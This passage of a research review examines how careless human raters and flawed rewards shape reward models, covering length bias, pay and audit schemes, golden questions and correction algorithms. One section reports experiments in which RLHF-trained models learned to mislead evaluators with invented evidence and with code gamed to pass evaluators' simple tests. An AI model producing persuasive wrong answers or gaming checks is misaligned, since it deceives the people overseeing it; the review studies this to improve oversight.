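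Wu isolated the model's own learning more directly by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which removed any information about what the raters preferred. A reward model trained on these data still gave scores that had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels (though the two figures appear to be different kinds of correlation). The link between score and length in the first model must have come from its earlier training or from chance patterns in the labels.

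This complicates the earlier calculation, in which random choices never make the reward model favour longer responses, because it assumes that the model starts out unbiased. If the model already favours longer responses, careless raters can do harm by failing to correct it.

### What reward models learn by heart

More recent work shows how a reward model can fit careful raters' choices without learning the right lesson from them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with the English part of Community Alignment. They included each pair of answers in 20 of the runs and left it out of five. They then calculated

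memorisation = P(rater's choice, pair included) − P(rater's choice, pair left out)

where each P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the rater's choice. A high value means that the model predicts the choice well only after training on that very pair. The researchers used 84 automatically measured features of each answer, along with information about the raters and the chatbots, to see which pairs had high values.

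On new pairs, the reward models tended to predict that raters would choose the longer or more complex answer. When a rater chose the simpler one, the models had to memorise the pair. In PRISM, the preferred answers in the most heavily memorised pairs were often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also tended to predict that raters would prefer answers that complied with a request, and memorised cases in which raters preferred a refusal.

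Suppose a rater looks up the right dose and picks the short answer because it gives that dose. The reward model may memorise her choice as an exception and still give longer answers higher rewards everywhere else. It will score well on the training data because it predicts her choice correctly there.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorised features of how the datasets were built. In PRISM, the chatbot that wrote an answer was the second-strongest predictor of memorisation, after the size of the rater's preference. The reward models learned to favour some chatbots' styles and memorised the cases in which a rater preferred a less popular chatbot. Some of this may be sensible, because people also tended to like the chatbots the models favoured. Community Alignment showed raters four answers from the same chatbot, so this cue was absent. There, the models memorised choices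 by people without education beyond secondary school, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

In a third pattern, the reward models improved most on training pairs in which the rater had strongly preferred one answer, but a strong preference didn't help them much on new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues think memory would be better used for difficult, close comparisons. In PRISM, the training method took the strength of the preference into account, which may explain part of the result, but Community Alignment showed the same pattern without that information.

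These associations can't show whether a preference for length began with the raters, the sample or the model's learning. The memorisation scores are also noisy because only five runs left out each pair, and the measured features explained only 33–39% of the scores' variation. A smaller set of runs with a larger model supported the same conclusions. The study didn't measure how carefully people rated the answers.

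### Labels made with more checking

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing what raters contribute. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from existing public datasets, and used people and language models to select 26 million for training. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers added each set to the data used to train an existing reward model.

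| What the annotators worked with | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| A full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The protocol required annotators to look up facts with a search engine and to have a language model run code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. Because the same people worked in every condition, differences between annotators can't explain the results. The three sets of pairs weren't identical, but reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by at most 0.6 points. The choice of pairs could therefore account for the gain of 0.4 from ordinary labelling, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that.

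Annotators who follow such a protocol probably work harder, but they also have better information. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of effort and information, and the researchers didn't measure effort. The results also don't show that ordinary annotators were lazy, since a conscientious person without a search engine can still miss a wrong dose.

Liu and colleagues also used a benchmark called RM-Bench to test how much reward models depend on style. Style favours the correct answer in the benchmark's easy pairs and the wrong one in its hard pairs, and guessing would give 50% accuracy on both.

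| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier model (27 billion parameters) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On the hard pairs, Skywork's earlier model chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. The new model is much smaller and uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so better data can apparently remove most of this dependence on style. But selecting the data changed both the labels and the mix of outputs, and we can't tell which mattered more.

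In tests on an earlier version of the dataset, training on another 12 million unselected pairs didn't improve on the original reward model. This would be expected if the labels shared errors that more data can't average out, but the extra pairs may also have been repetitive. Many public datasets use labels from language models, so human raters aren't responsible for all the errors.

None of these studies measured how hard raters worked on preference comparisons and then trained a reward model on the resulting labels. The closest is a study of a different task, in which Malaviya and colleagues found that models did worse when trained on reading questions from workers who showed more signs of shortcuts. For preferences, researchers could randomly give one group of raters enough paid time and sources to check each pair, give another group neither, and record how both groups worked. They could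 then train the same reward model separately on each group's labels for the same pairs. Because the outputs being compared and the learning method would be identical, any systematic difference in how much the two models rewarded length would have to come from the raters.

### When training makes errors harder to catch

A system trained on a biased reward may produce errors that raters find harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions about long passages and programming problems. They gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students up to ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

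| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved its outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators tried just as hard, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence.

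The programming task is the clearest example of a shortcut becoming a training target. In a pilot, evaluators usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests (2.4 on average), so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one evaluator's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more strongly than evaluators' verdicts did with true correctness (0.49).

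After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. When the researchers instead trained models to give correct answers or pass the full set of tests, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward contributed to the problem.

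The question-answering results are less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage the question was about. The language model received only the beginning of it, and they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. With no way to learn the right answers, the language model could raise its reward only by sounding convincing.

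Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only this setting and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

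Because the reward model in the original experiment did not have the passage, the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary training produces misleading answers, though it is a fair picture of an extreme case. A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater who never opens the source, and training a system on such judgements rewards persuasive answers whether or not they are right.

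The programming reward came from running tests, so this criticism applies less to it. But the training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run that experiment without these limits.

### How much error can training tolerate?

Current methods arguably cope well with imperfect raters. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A rater who clicks at random disagrees with a careful rater half the time, so swapping 10% of the labels does about as much damage as having 20% of raters click at random.

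Wu stresses that as more labels are swapped, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrinks much faster than accuracy does. The gap halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for one model and 32.6% for a larger one. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model ranks answers incorrectly, though. In the painkiller example, swapping 18.75% of the labels would also halve the gap, but the correct answer would still come first.

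*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar tolerance of random labels. When a quarter of the labels were random, reward models scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a widely used test, and 0.655 on RM-Bench, both close to their scores without the added noise. Scores fell more on difficult chat and reasoning questions than on safety questions. When all the labels were random, scores fell to about chance.

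Real labels can also improve a chatbot, despite any shortcuts they contain. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained directly on the original human preferences beat the models they started from in 59.4% of comparisons on a summarisation dataset, but only 51.0% on Anthropic's data. Reversing the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores led to larger gains on both. This suggests that more of those labels were wrong than right, but it doesn't show why the raters chose them.

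Much of this tolerance depends on errors being random, and a correction that assumes the wrong kind of error can be worse than no correction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares swapping preference labels at random with swapping them according to length, which makes shorter answers look better. When at least 20% of labels were swapped according to length, a training method designed to cope with noisy labels did worse than ordinary direct preference optimisation.

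The penalty for drifting also protects developers, as does software that checks the answers for some tasks. Even in the painkiller example, most raters would have to judge by length before the reward model preferred the wrong dose. These are good reasons to doubt that shortcuts usually make trained systems worse than their starting points.

Developers may not notice a bias that labellers share. If the people who label a benchmark also judge answers by length, a reward model with the same bias will score well on it. Even a benchmark with accurate labels can hide the problem if style usually favours the right answer. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench, but it was right on only 42.1% of the pairs in which style favoured the wrong answer.

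## Can effort be raised or checked while the data are collected?

A developer may be unable to tell careless choices from careful ones once they are in the same dataset. While the raters are still working, though, it can check their work and tie pay to the results, or make careful work easier. The evidence on pay is mostly mathematical, while the evidence on helping raters comes largely from online experiments with factual questions, and the evidence on modelling the learner comes from small teaching tasks.

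### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a shortcut saves a rater four minutes on a comparison, worth $0.67 to her at $10 an hour. The company audits 5% of items. A careful rater fails an audited item 10% of the time, through honest mistakes or disagreement with the auditor, and a rater who takes the shortcut fails 40% of the time. The shortcut therefore raises her chance of a penalty by 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 1.5 percentage points per item. It stops being worthwhile only if

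penalty > $0.667 / 0.015 ≈ $44

If she earns $1 per comparison, refusing to pay for the failed item is too small a penalty. Even if the company audited every item, the penalty would have to exceed $2.22. The company has to withhold something larger, such as a bonus for a whole batch or future work.

Large penalties also fall on careful raters. In a batch of 200 comparisons with ten audits, a careful rater would fail one audit on average and lose $44. The company would have to pay about $0.22 more per comparison to make up for this. If it dismissed anyone who failed an audit, she would have a 65% chance of losing the job in each batch.

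### Paying for effort the company can't see

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party pays another for work whose quality it can't observe directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to preference annotation in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a rater chooses a commitment level η, the share of comparisons she considers carefully. On those, she answers like a random member of the population, so if 70% of people prefer A, she picks A 70% of the time. On the rest, she picks either answer with equal probability. Higher commitment takes more effort, and the company can base her pay only on her performance on n monitored items.

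The researchers compare the company's payoff with what it would get if it could see η. They prove that the shortfall shrinks as n grows, at a speed that depends on the contract:

- With an all-or-nothing bonus for passing the check, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).
- With pay that rises steadily with the score, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract improves on that rate.

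Monitoring 1,000 items instead of 10 would cut the first shortfall about 17-fold and the second 100-fold. These rates apply when many items are monitored, so they don't show which contract is better with only ten.

The shortfall exists because the theory assumes that raters dislike risk. When pay depends partly on which items the company happens to check, the company has to offer more to make the job worth taking. If raters didn't mind risk and the company could set any payment, there would be no shortfall, however few items it checked. The $44 penalty shows why that isn't much help in practice.

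An all-or-nothing bonus also gives raters a reason to do just enough to earn it. Suppose the company pays the rater in the example a $175 bonus if she fails no more than two of her ten audits. If she cares only about her average earnings, careful work on all 200 comparisons is now slightly better for her than taking the shortcut on all of them. But she does better still by taking the shortcut on about 30. The bonus has to reach about $258 before she gains nothing from the shortcut.

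Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the result for bonuses to a wider class of tests. They note that steady pay, despite its faster rate, gives the company less definite control over raters' effort. Both papers study contracts through proofs and simulations, so they don't show how real raters would respond to the different kinds of pay.

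### When a check punishes honest disagreement

An audit usually compares the rater's choice with an expert's. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, the two agree with probability

P(agree) = ½ + ½cη, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

Here p is the share of people who prefer answer A, and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.95, c is 0.81, and a fully committed rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who tosses a coin. If both are 0.6, c is only 0.04, and the fully committed rater agrees 52% of the time. A company that cut pay for each disagreement would penalise the committed rater on 48% of such questions, almost as often as someone who hadn't read them.

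Telling the two apart therefore takes many audits. The researchers used four preference datasets to calculate how many items an auditor would need to check, even if the auditor knew exactly how the population would divide on every question. On three of the datasets, it took 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. If each rater labels 1,000 items a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of each rater's items, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling. The fourth dataset, from Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

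The researchers propose giving raters some items twice and checking whether their answers match. The probability of a match is ½ + ½(1 − δ)η, where η is the share of items on which the rater is committed and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. With δ at 0.02, the value in their contract simulations, a fully committed rater gives the same answer 99% of the time, and one who is committed on 80% of items does so 89% of the time. The check doesn't require an expert or penalise unusual views.

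However, like other consistency checks, it misses raters who always pick the longer answer, and paying for consistency would reward them for adopting that rule. A δ of 0.02 also looks optimistic for close pairs.

### Golden questions

A golden question is a test item with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary items. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for a good one. Its answer should be certain, because otherwise a wrong reply may be honest disagreement. It should also look like the other items, so that raters can't save their effort for the tests. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, since raters can more easily get around a small set.

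One method finds candidate pairs by using a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then keeping the pairs it is most confident about. Experts can then remove unsuitable pairs. On most of six datasets, a Skywork reward model agreed with more than 90% of the existing labels for the 10% of pairs it was most confident about.

This method may select questions that raters can get right by using shortcuts. If a reward model overvalues length, it will probably be most confident when the better answer is also longer, and a rater who goes by length will pass. The painkiller pair would be a better test, because the answer is certain, the format is ordinary and the longer answer is the wrong choice. If golden questions like this made shortcuts fail 90% of the time instead of 40%, the penalty in the earlier example could fall from $44 to about $17.

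The researchers tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were tests, which looked like ordinary questions to half the participants. The other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common kind of attention check. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting the tests right.

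| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven questions, if both tests were right | If at least one test was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking golden question | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Question with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking tests were better at separating accurate raters from less accurate ones, with a gap of 11.1 percentage points compared with 7.0. But the difference between those gaps is less than a third of a question per person, and with only 45 people in each group it could be due to chance. The researchers also chose ordinary questions with fairly clear answers, so the results may not carry over to close comparisons.

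The experiment doesn't show that golden questions make people try harder, because both groups had tests and a bonus. To find out, researchers would need a group with neither. They would also need test items that take real checking, because passing an easy test is weak evidence that a rater looks things up.

### Making careful work easier

A company can also reduce the time a shortcut saves. If a rater has the relevant source in front of her, so that skipping the check saves one minute instead of four, the penalty needed to deter her falls from $44 to $11.

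One approach is to split a judgement into specific questions. Before asking which painkiller answer is better, the form could ask what dose each answer gives and whether it matches the official label. The rater then doesn't have to work out what to check, and a blank reply shows which step she skipped. Inference scaffolding, the added step in the graph task, helped teachers in a similar way. But a specific question doesn't give the rater a fact she lacks, and Hosking and colleagues' workers missed most factual errors even when asked about them separately.

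Supplying evidence addresses that problem more directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind. Online raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The researchers also built an AI checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a verdict. The checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of unaided raters on 80.6%.

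On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, though, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people could see the checker's search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that they were right on about 85% of those 280 sentences.

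Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of AI help for raters and found that showing the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made raters rely on it too much. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This makes sense if raters want to save effort, because a verdict, unlike a quotation, lets them stop reading. The researchers cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it.

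As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer began to make them less accurate. Raters on a six-week contract get a lot of practice, so a company would have to keep testing whether its assistance still works.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

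The same experiment included help with subtasks, which is the closest test here of splitting up the work. When the AI was right, people with this help were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw the top two answers, and about 8 points less accurate than people working alone. Dividing a task can evidently make it harder, perhaps because people have to put the parts back together.

AI critiques, which point out possible flaws in an output, have a mixed record too. In their review of earlier work, Jain and colleagues describe a critic model, CriticGPT, that outperformed individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone.

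### Training raters to fit the preference model

A developer can also ask raters to choose in the way its algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with driving games in which a vehicle gains or loses points. They studied partial return (the points scored within a clip), regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best available) and change in expected return, which reflects both decisions and luck. If a good gamble fails, regret is zero, but expected return has fallen.

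They tested three ways of steering people's choices:

- They calculated each clip's partial return or regret and showed it to participants. Choices then closely followed whichever model the researchers were aiming for, but a developer can do this only if it already knows the reward function it is trying to learn.
- They trained participants to apply one of the models. This also worked well in the game used for training. When trained participants moved to a new domain, their choices no longer followed either model, and the researchers suspect that applying the training there was too tiring.
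- They changed only the wording of the question. This takes the least effort, but it worked only for some models in some settings.

The researchers argue that these methods change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. This is easier to show in a game, where the points stay the same, than with text, where nobody knows a rater's true reward function. Training a rater to value thoroughness, for example, could change what she considers a good answer. The methods are also more relevant to long conversations than to single replies, because the preference models mostly agree on single replies.

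### Learners that show what they have understood

Teachers can model a learner with less work if it shows them what it has learned. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, had 87 people teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught once without feedback and once with it. With feedback, before seeing the right answer, the learner moved towards the bin it predicted.

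| Learner's starting point | Teacher's estimate of what it knew | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference between rules | More accurate | No change |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | No clear improvement | Improved |
| Unable to take shape into account | More accurate for the outer ring | Got worse |

Feedback changed how people taught. When the learner favoured the nearest bin or couldn't use shape, teachers gave more examples from the outer ring, where it performed poorly. This helped the learner that favoured the nearest bin, but the one that couldn't use shape could never learn the rule, and teachers gave it more examples before giving up. Practice may account for some of the improvement because everyone taught without feedback first, although participants had completed a trial task beforehand.

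The researchers then had 17 students teach a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected. Only nine realised what its gaze meant. When the robot gave this feedback, it learned better from those nine but not from the others. Hardly anyone noticed that it moved its head more slowly when it was less sure.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that estimates what its teacher believes it knows. Participants taught it a rule for sorting cards by one feature, such as colour or shape. When the learner detected a likely misunderstanding, it told the teacher what they seemed to be teaching and which other rule was still possible. For comparison, participants also taught two versions that could report only the learner's own beliefs. One made extra statements when the full version would have made them, and the other made them at random times.

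Among the 30 people whose data the researchers analysed, the messages about misunderstandings led teachers to choose more informative cards next. Teachers rated feedback from the learner that sent these messages as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others. Timing also had an effect. After a single statement, teachers chose more informative cards for both versions of the learner with well-timed feedback than for the version with random timing.

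But Callaghan and colleagues found no significant change in several measures of efficiency:

- how long teachers thought before placing a card;
- how long the session lasted;
- how many unnecessary cards they placed after the learner had worked out the rule.

Teachers also weren't significantly more confident that the learner understood. Weak evidence suggested that they finished with fewer cards overall. The feedback therefore seems to have improved the teaching without saving time. The study didn't measure mental effort directly. The researchers think the task may have been too simple for larger differences to appear.

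Preference raters can't choose the next example, so they have less use for such detail. If a chatbot told a rater that it often confuses two drugs, she could judge whether it would make good use of a question about other medicines. But a chatbot's description of its own weaknesses may be wrong, whereas the card learner's statements came from beliefs that the program could read exactly.

### How far researchers have tested each remedy

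The table ranks the remedies by how close the tests came to a finished chatbot. It includes the labelling protocol from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The last row differs from the others because people were directly teaching simple sorting programs.

| Remedy | What researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with search engines and AI assistants | Reward model | Larger benchmark gain than from ordinary labelling |
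| Evidence without a verdict | Accuracy of labels | Improved at first, but not after practice |
| AI's suggested answers | Accuracy of answers | Improved mainly when the AI was right |
| Golden questions | Accuracy of labels | Identified better raters, with no test of whether effort rose |
| Training and rewording | Fit to a preference model in games | Worked in places, but training didn't transfer |
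| Repeated items and pay contracts | Proofs and simulations | Favourable if careless raters choose at random |
| Learners that reveal what they know | What a sorting program learned | Improved in one of three online conditions |

None of these experiments measured how the labels affected a finished chatbot. Giving raters evidence has the best support, since it improved labels in one study and was part of a protocol that improved a reward model in another. It can also help raters who were already trying. A penalty may persuade a rater to look up the painkiller dose, but it can't help her if she has no reliable source.

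## Can the learning algorithm correct for shortcuts?

A developer that already has its labels can still change what the learning algorithm infers from each choice, even though it's too late to give the raters better sources or a bigger bonus. It might give suspicious comparisons less weight, estimate how each rater works, use the time a choice took, or model what the rater believed about the answers. Researchers have tested these corrections mostly through proofs and simulations, and each one requires information that the choice alone doesn't contain.

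### Trusting some comparisons less

Horter and colleagues set the rationality parameter β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ (theta) is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. With those settings, β is about 0.95 when D is 0.3 and about 0.05 when D is 0.5, so the method comes close to dropping suspicious labels.

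A lower β weakens a biased label but doesn't reverse it. Suppose a rater picks B, the long painkiller answer with the wrong dose, and the reward model currently scores both answers equally. The label pushes B's score above A's with a force of β/2, which is 0.5 when β = 1, 0.05 when β = 0.1 and zero when β = 0. The force is never negative, so the reward model can learn that A is better only from raters who chose A.

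Now suppose that 60 raters choose B and 40 choose A.

| β for those who chose B | β for those who chose A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B ahead by 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | A ahead by 2.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | B ahead by 4.05 |

Lowering β for everyone makes B's lead larger, because a 60–40 split among unreliable raters implies a bigger underlying difference. The correction works only if the judge treats one choice as more reliable than the other. Horter and colleagues saw this in a small test with 21 questions. The trained model answered 54.6% correctly when the judge considered the chosen answer, but 9.4% when it considered only whether a question tended to provoke bias, about the same as without the correction (9.9%).

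Their main experiment used questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first information they see. No human raters took part. Instead, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one for each question and marked the biased answer as preferred in a set share of the comparisons. Before training on these comparisons, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

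| Training labels that favoured the biased answer | Unbiased answers after training, β fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers after training, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains are large, but they depend on the judge. With three in four labels biased, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points on each of the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time. It rose by at most one point on the four types where the judge did little better than chance. The judge in effect determines which answer is right, and the researchers don't report results from training on its choices directly, which would show how much the raters' labels contributed.

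The experiment also didn't test shortcuts such as going by length. To lower β for the rater who chose B, the judge would have to detect that the dose was wrong.

### Estimating how each rater works

If several raters judge each pair, their disagreements give some evidence about who is reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a true preference, which may be a tie. For each rater j, they estimate Cⱼ(t, k), the probability that she answers k when the true preference is t. The algorithm alternates between inferring the true preferences from the raters' answers and re-estimating the raters from those preferences. The inference step is

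P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, k₁) × C₂(t, k₂) × …

where π(t) is how common t is overall and k₁, k₂ and so on are the answers the raters gave.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time chooses A, and two who are each right 60% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be right beforehand and ties are impossible, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, so the more reliable rater outweighs the other two. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, though under the published formula an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report that their method does better than standard training methods on alignment benchmarks.

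Multiplying the probabilities assumes that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer and the other two check which answer is correct. The longer answer wins every vote, so an algorithm that starts from the majority will estimate that the three are never wrong. If the longer answer is correct in 60% of pairs, a careful rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with the majority in only 58% of pairs, and will look unreliable. The correction then removes the influence of the only people who checked. It could also remove the influence of a rater with unusual values.

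Instead of relying on the majority, a developer could weight each rater's labels by how consistent her answers are, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests. This would protect a careful rater who disagrees with the others, but it would also give a high weight to someone who always judges by length. *PEBS* (2026) describes a gentler adjustment that shifts and stretches the reward scale for each rater, with both amounts pulled towards the group's average. This helps when raters use the scale differently, but it doesn't show whether any of them are checking the responses.

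A single reliability score also hides what a rater is doing. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, instead infer which strategy a person follows. In their simulation, a robot learns which screws count as short from a person who points to one short screw per round. Some people point to a short screw close to the cut-off, which tells the robot the most, and others pick a short screw at random. The robot updates its belief about the cut-off and the strategy together:

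new belief(cut-off, strategy) ∝ old belief(cut-off, strategy) × P(action | cut-off, strategy)

Across 100,000 simulated people, this robot made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy or that never updated the odds they gave each strategy. It also recovered from a bad starting guess. When 90% of people chose screws near the cut-off but the robot started with equal odds on the two strategies, its performance still approached that of a robot that was given each person's strategy.

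The same method could apply to raters. Suppose a rater either checks the answers and is right 90% of the time, or goes by length and picks the longer answer 95% of the time. Both are equally likely at first. She then picks the longer answer five times in a row. If longer answers are correct half the time, the probability that she goes by length rises to 96%. If they are correct 90% of the time, it rises only to 68%, because a careful rater would usually make the same choices. Golden questions where the shorter answer is correct are much more informative. If she picks the longer answer on just one of them, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

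Once the algorithm is confident that a rater chooses answers by length, it stops treating her choices as evidence of which answer is correct. This is better than treating her as a slightly noisy judge of quality. But the algorithm's list has to include her strategy, and Losey and O'Malley assume that each person sticks to one strategy. A rater who checks answers in the morning and skims them in the afternoon would break that assumption, although Losey and O'Malley suggest that the robot could gradually discount old evidence.

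All of these methods require a record of which labels came from the same person. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that rater identifiers aren't reliably available, and that developers usually have no direct record of a rater's condition or of the material she has already seen. Without such records, an algorithm can't easily distinguish a careless rater from a careful one who is tired.

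### Using response time

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate u, the difference in value between the two options. The distance to each barrier, a, reflects how cautious the person is. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with β = 2a.

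The table shows what the model predicts when a = 1, with time in arbitrary units.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices barely distinguish a difference of 2 from a difference of 3, because people nearly always choose the better option in both cases. But their decisions are about a third faster when the difference is 3. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the relationship

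u / a = average choice / average decision time

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. They fitted the model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated an algorithm that had to find the person's favourite option in a limited time. Including decision times consistently reduced its errors. In a separate test on artificial data, they helped most when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

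A rater can also be quick because she took a shortcut. A less cautious rater has a lower barrier, so she decides faster and less consistently. Halving the barrier, a, doubles u/a, which makes her preferences look twice as strong as those of a more careful person who values the answers the same way. If the algorithm analyses her separately, it still ranks her options correctly, but errors arise when it compares the strength of her preferences with other people's.

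Judging responses by length causes a more serious problem. Suppose careful raters spend four minutes on the painkiller pair and choose A 90% of the time, while raters who go by length spend half a minute and choose A 20% of the time.

| | Average choice (A = +1, B = −1) | Decision time | Apparent strength per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | +0.8 | 4 minutes | +0.2 |
| Raters who go by length | −0.6 | 0.5 minutes | −1.2 |

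A shortcut choice looks like a preference six times as strong as a careful one. If 30% of raters choose by length, A wins 69% of the votes, but the average apparent strength is −0.22, so B comes out ahead. The developer could avoid this by adding up everyone's choices and dividing by their total time. A would then keep its lead, because dividing by a positive number can't change which option won the vote. For the same reason, this method can't put A ahead if most raters take the shortcut.

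Newer methods still need to account for haste. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each rater her own drift, which allows for different values. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone can't always reveal the preferences of a new type of person, and shows that adding response times can solve this. But its model gives everyone the same barrier, an assumption that is least likely to hold for raters in a hurry.

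Differences in reading time also make response times harder to interpret. Li and colleagues assume that each person needs a fixed time to take in a question before weighing the options. They found that not giving the algorithm this time made little difference, but their simulations kept it constant. A pair of chatbot answers might take twenty seconds or five minutes to read, so a slow choice may only mean that the text was long. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to train reward models, acknowledges that the link between response speed and strength of preference is complex.

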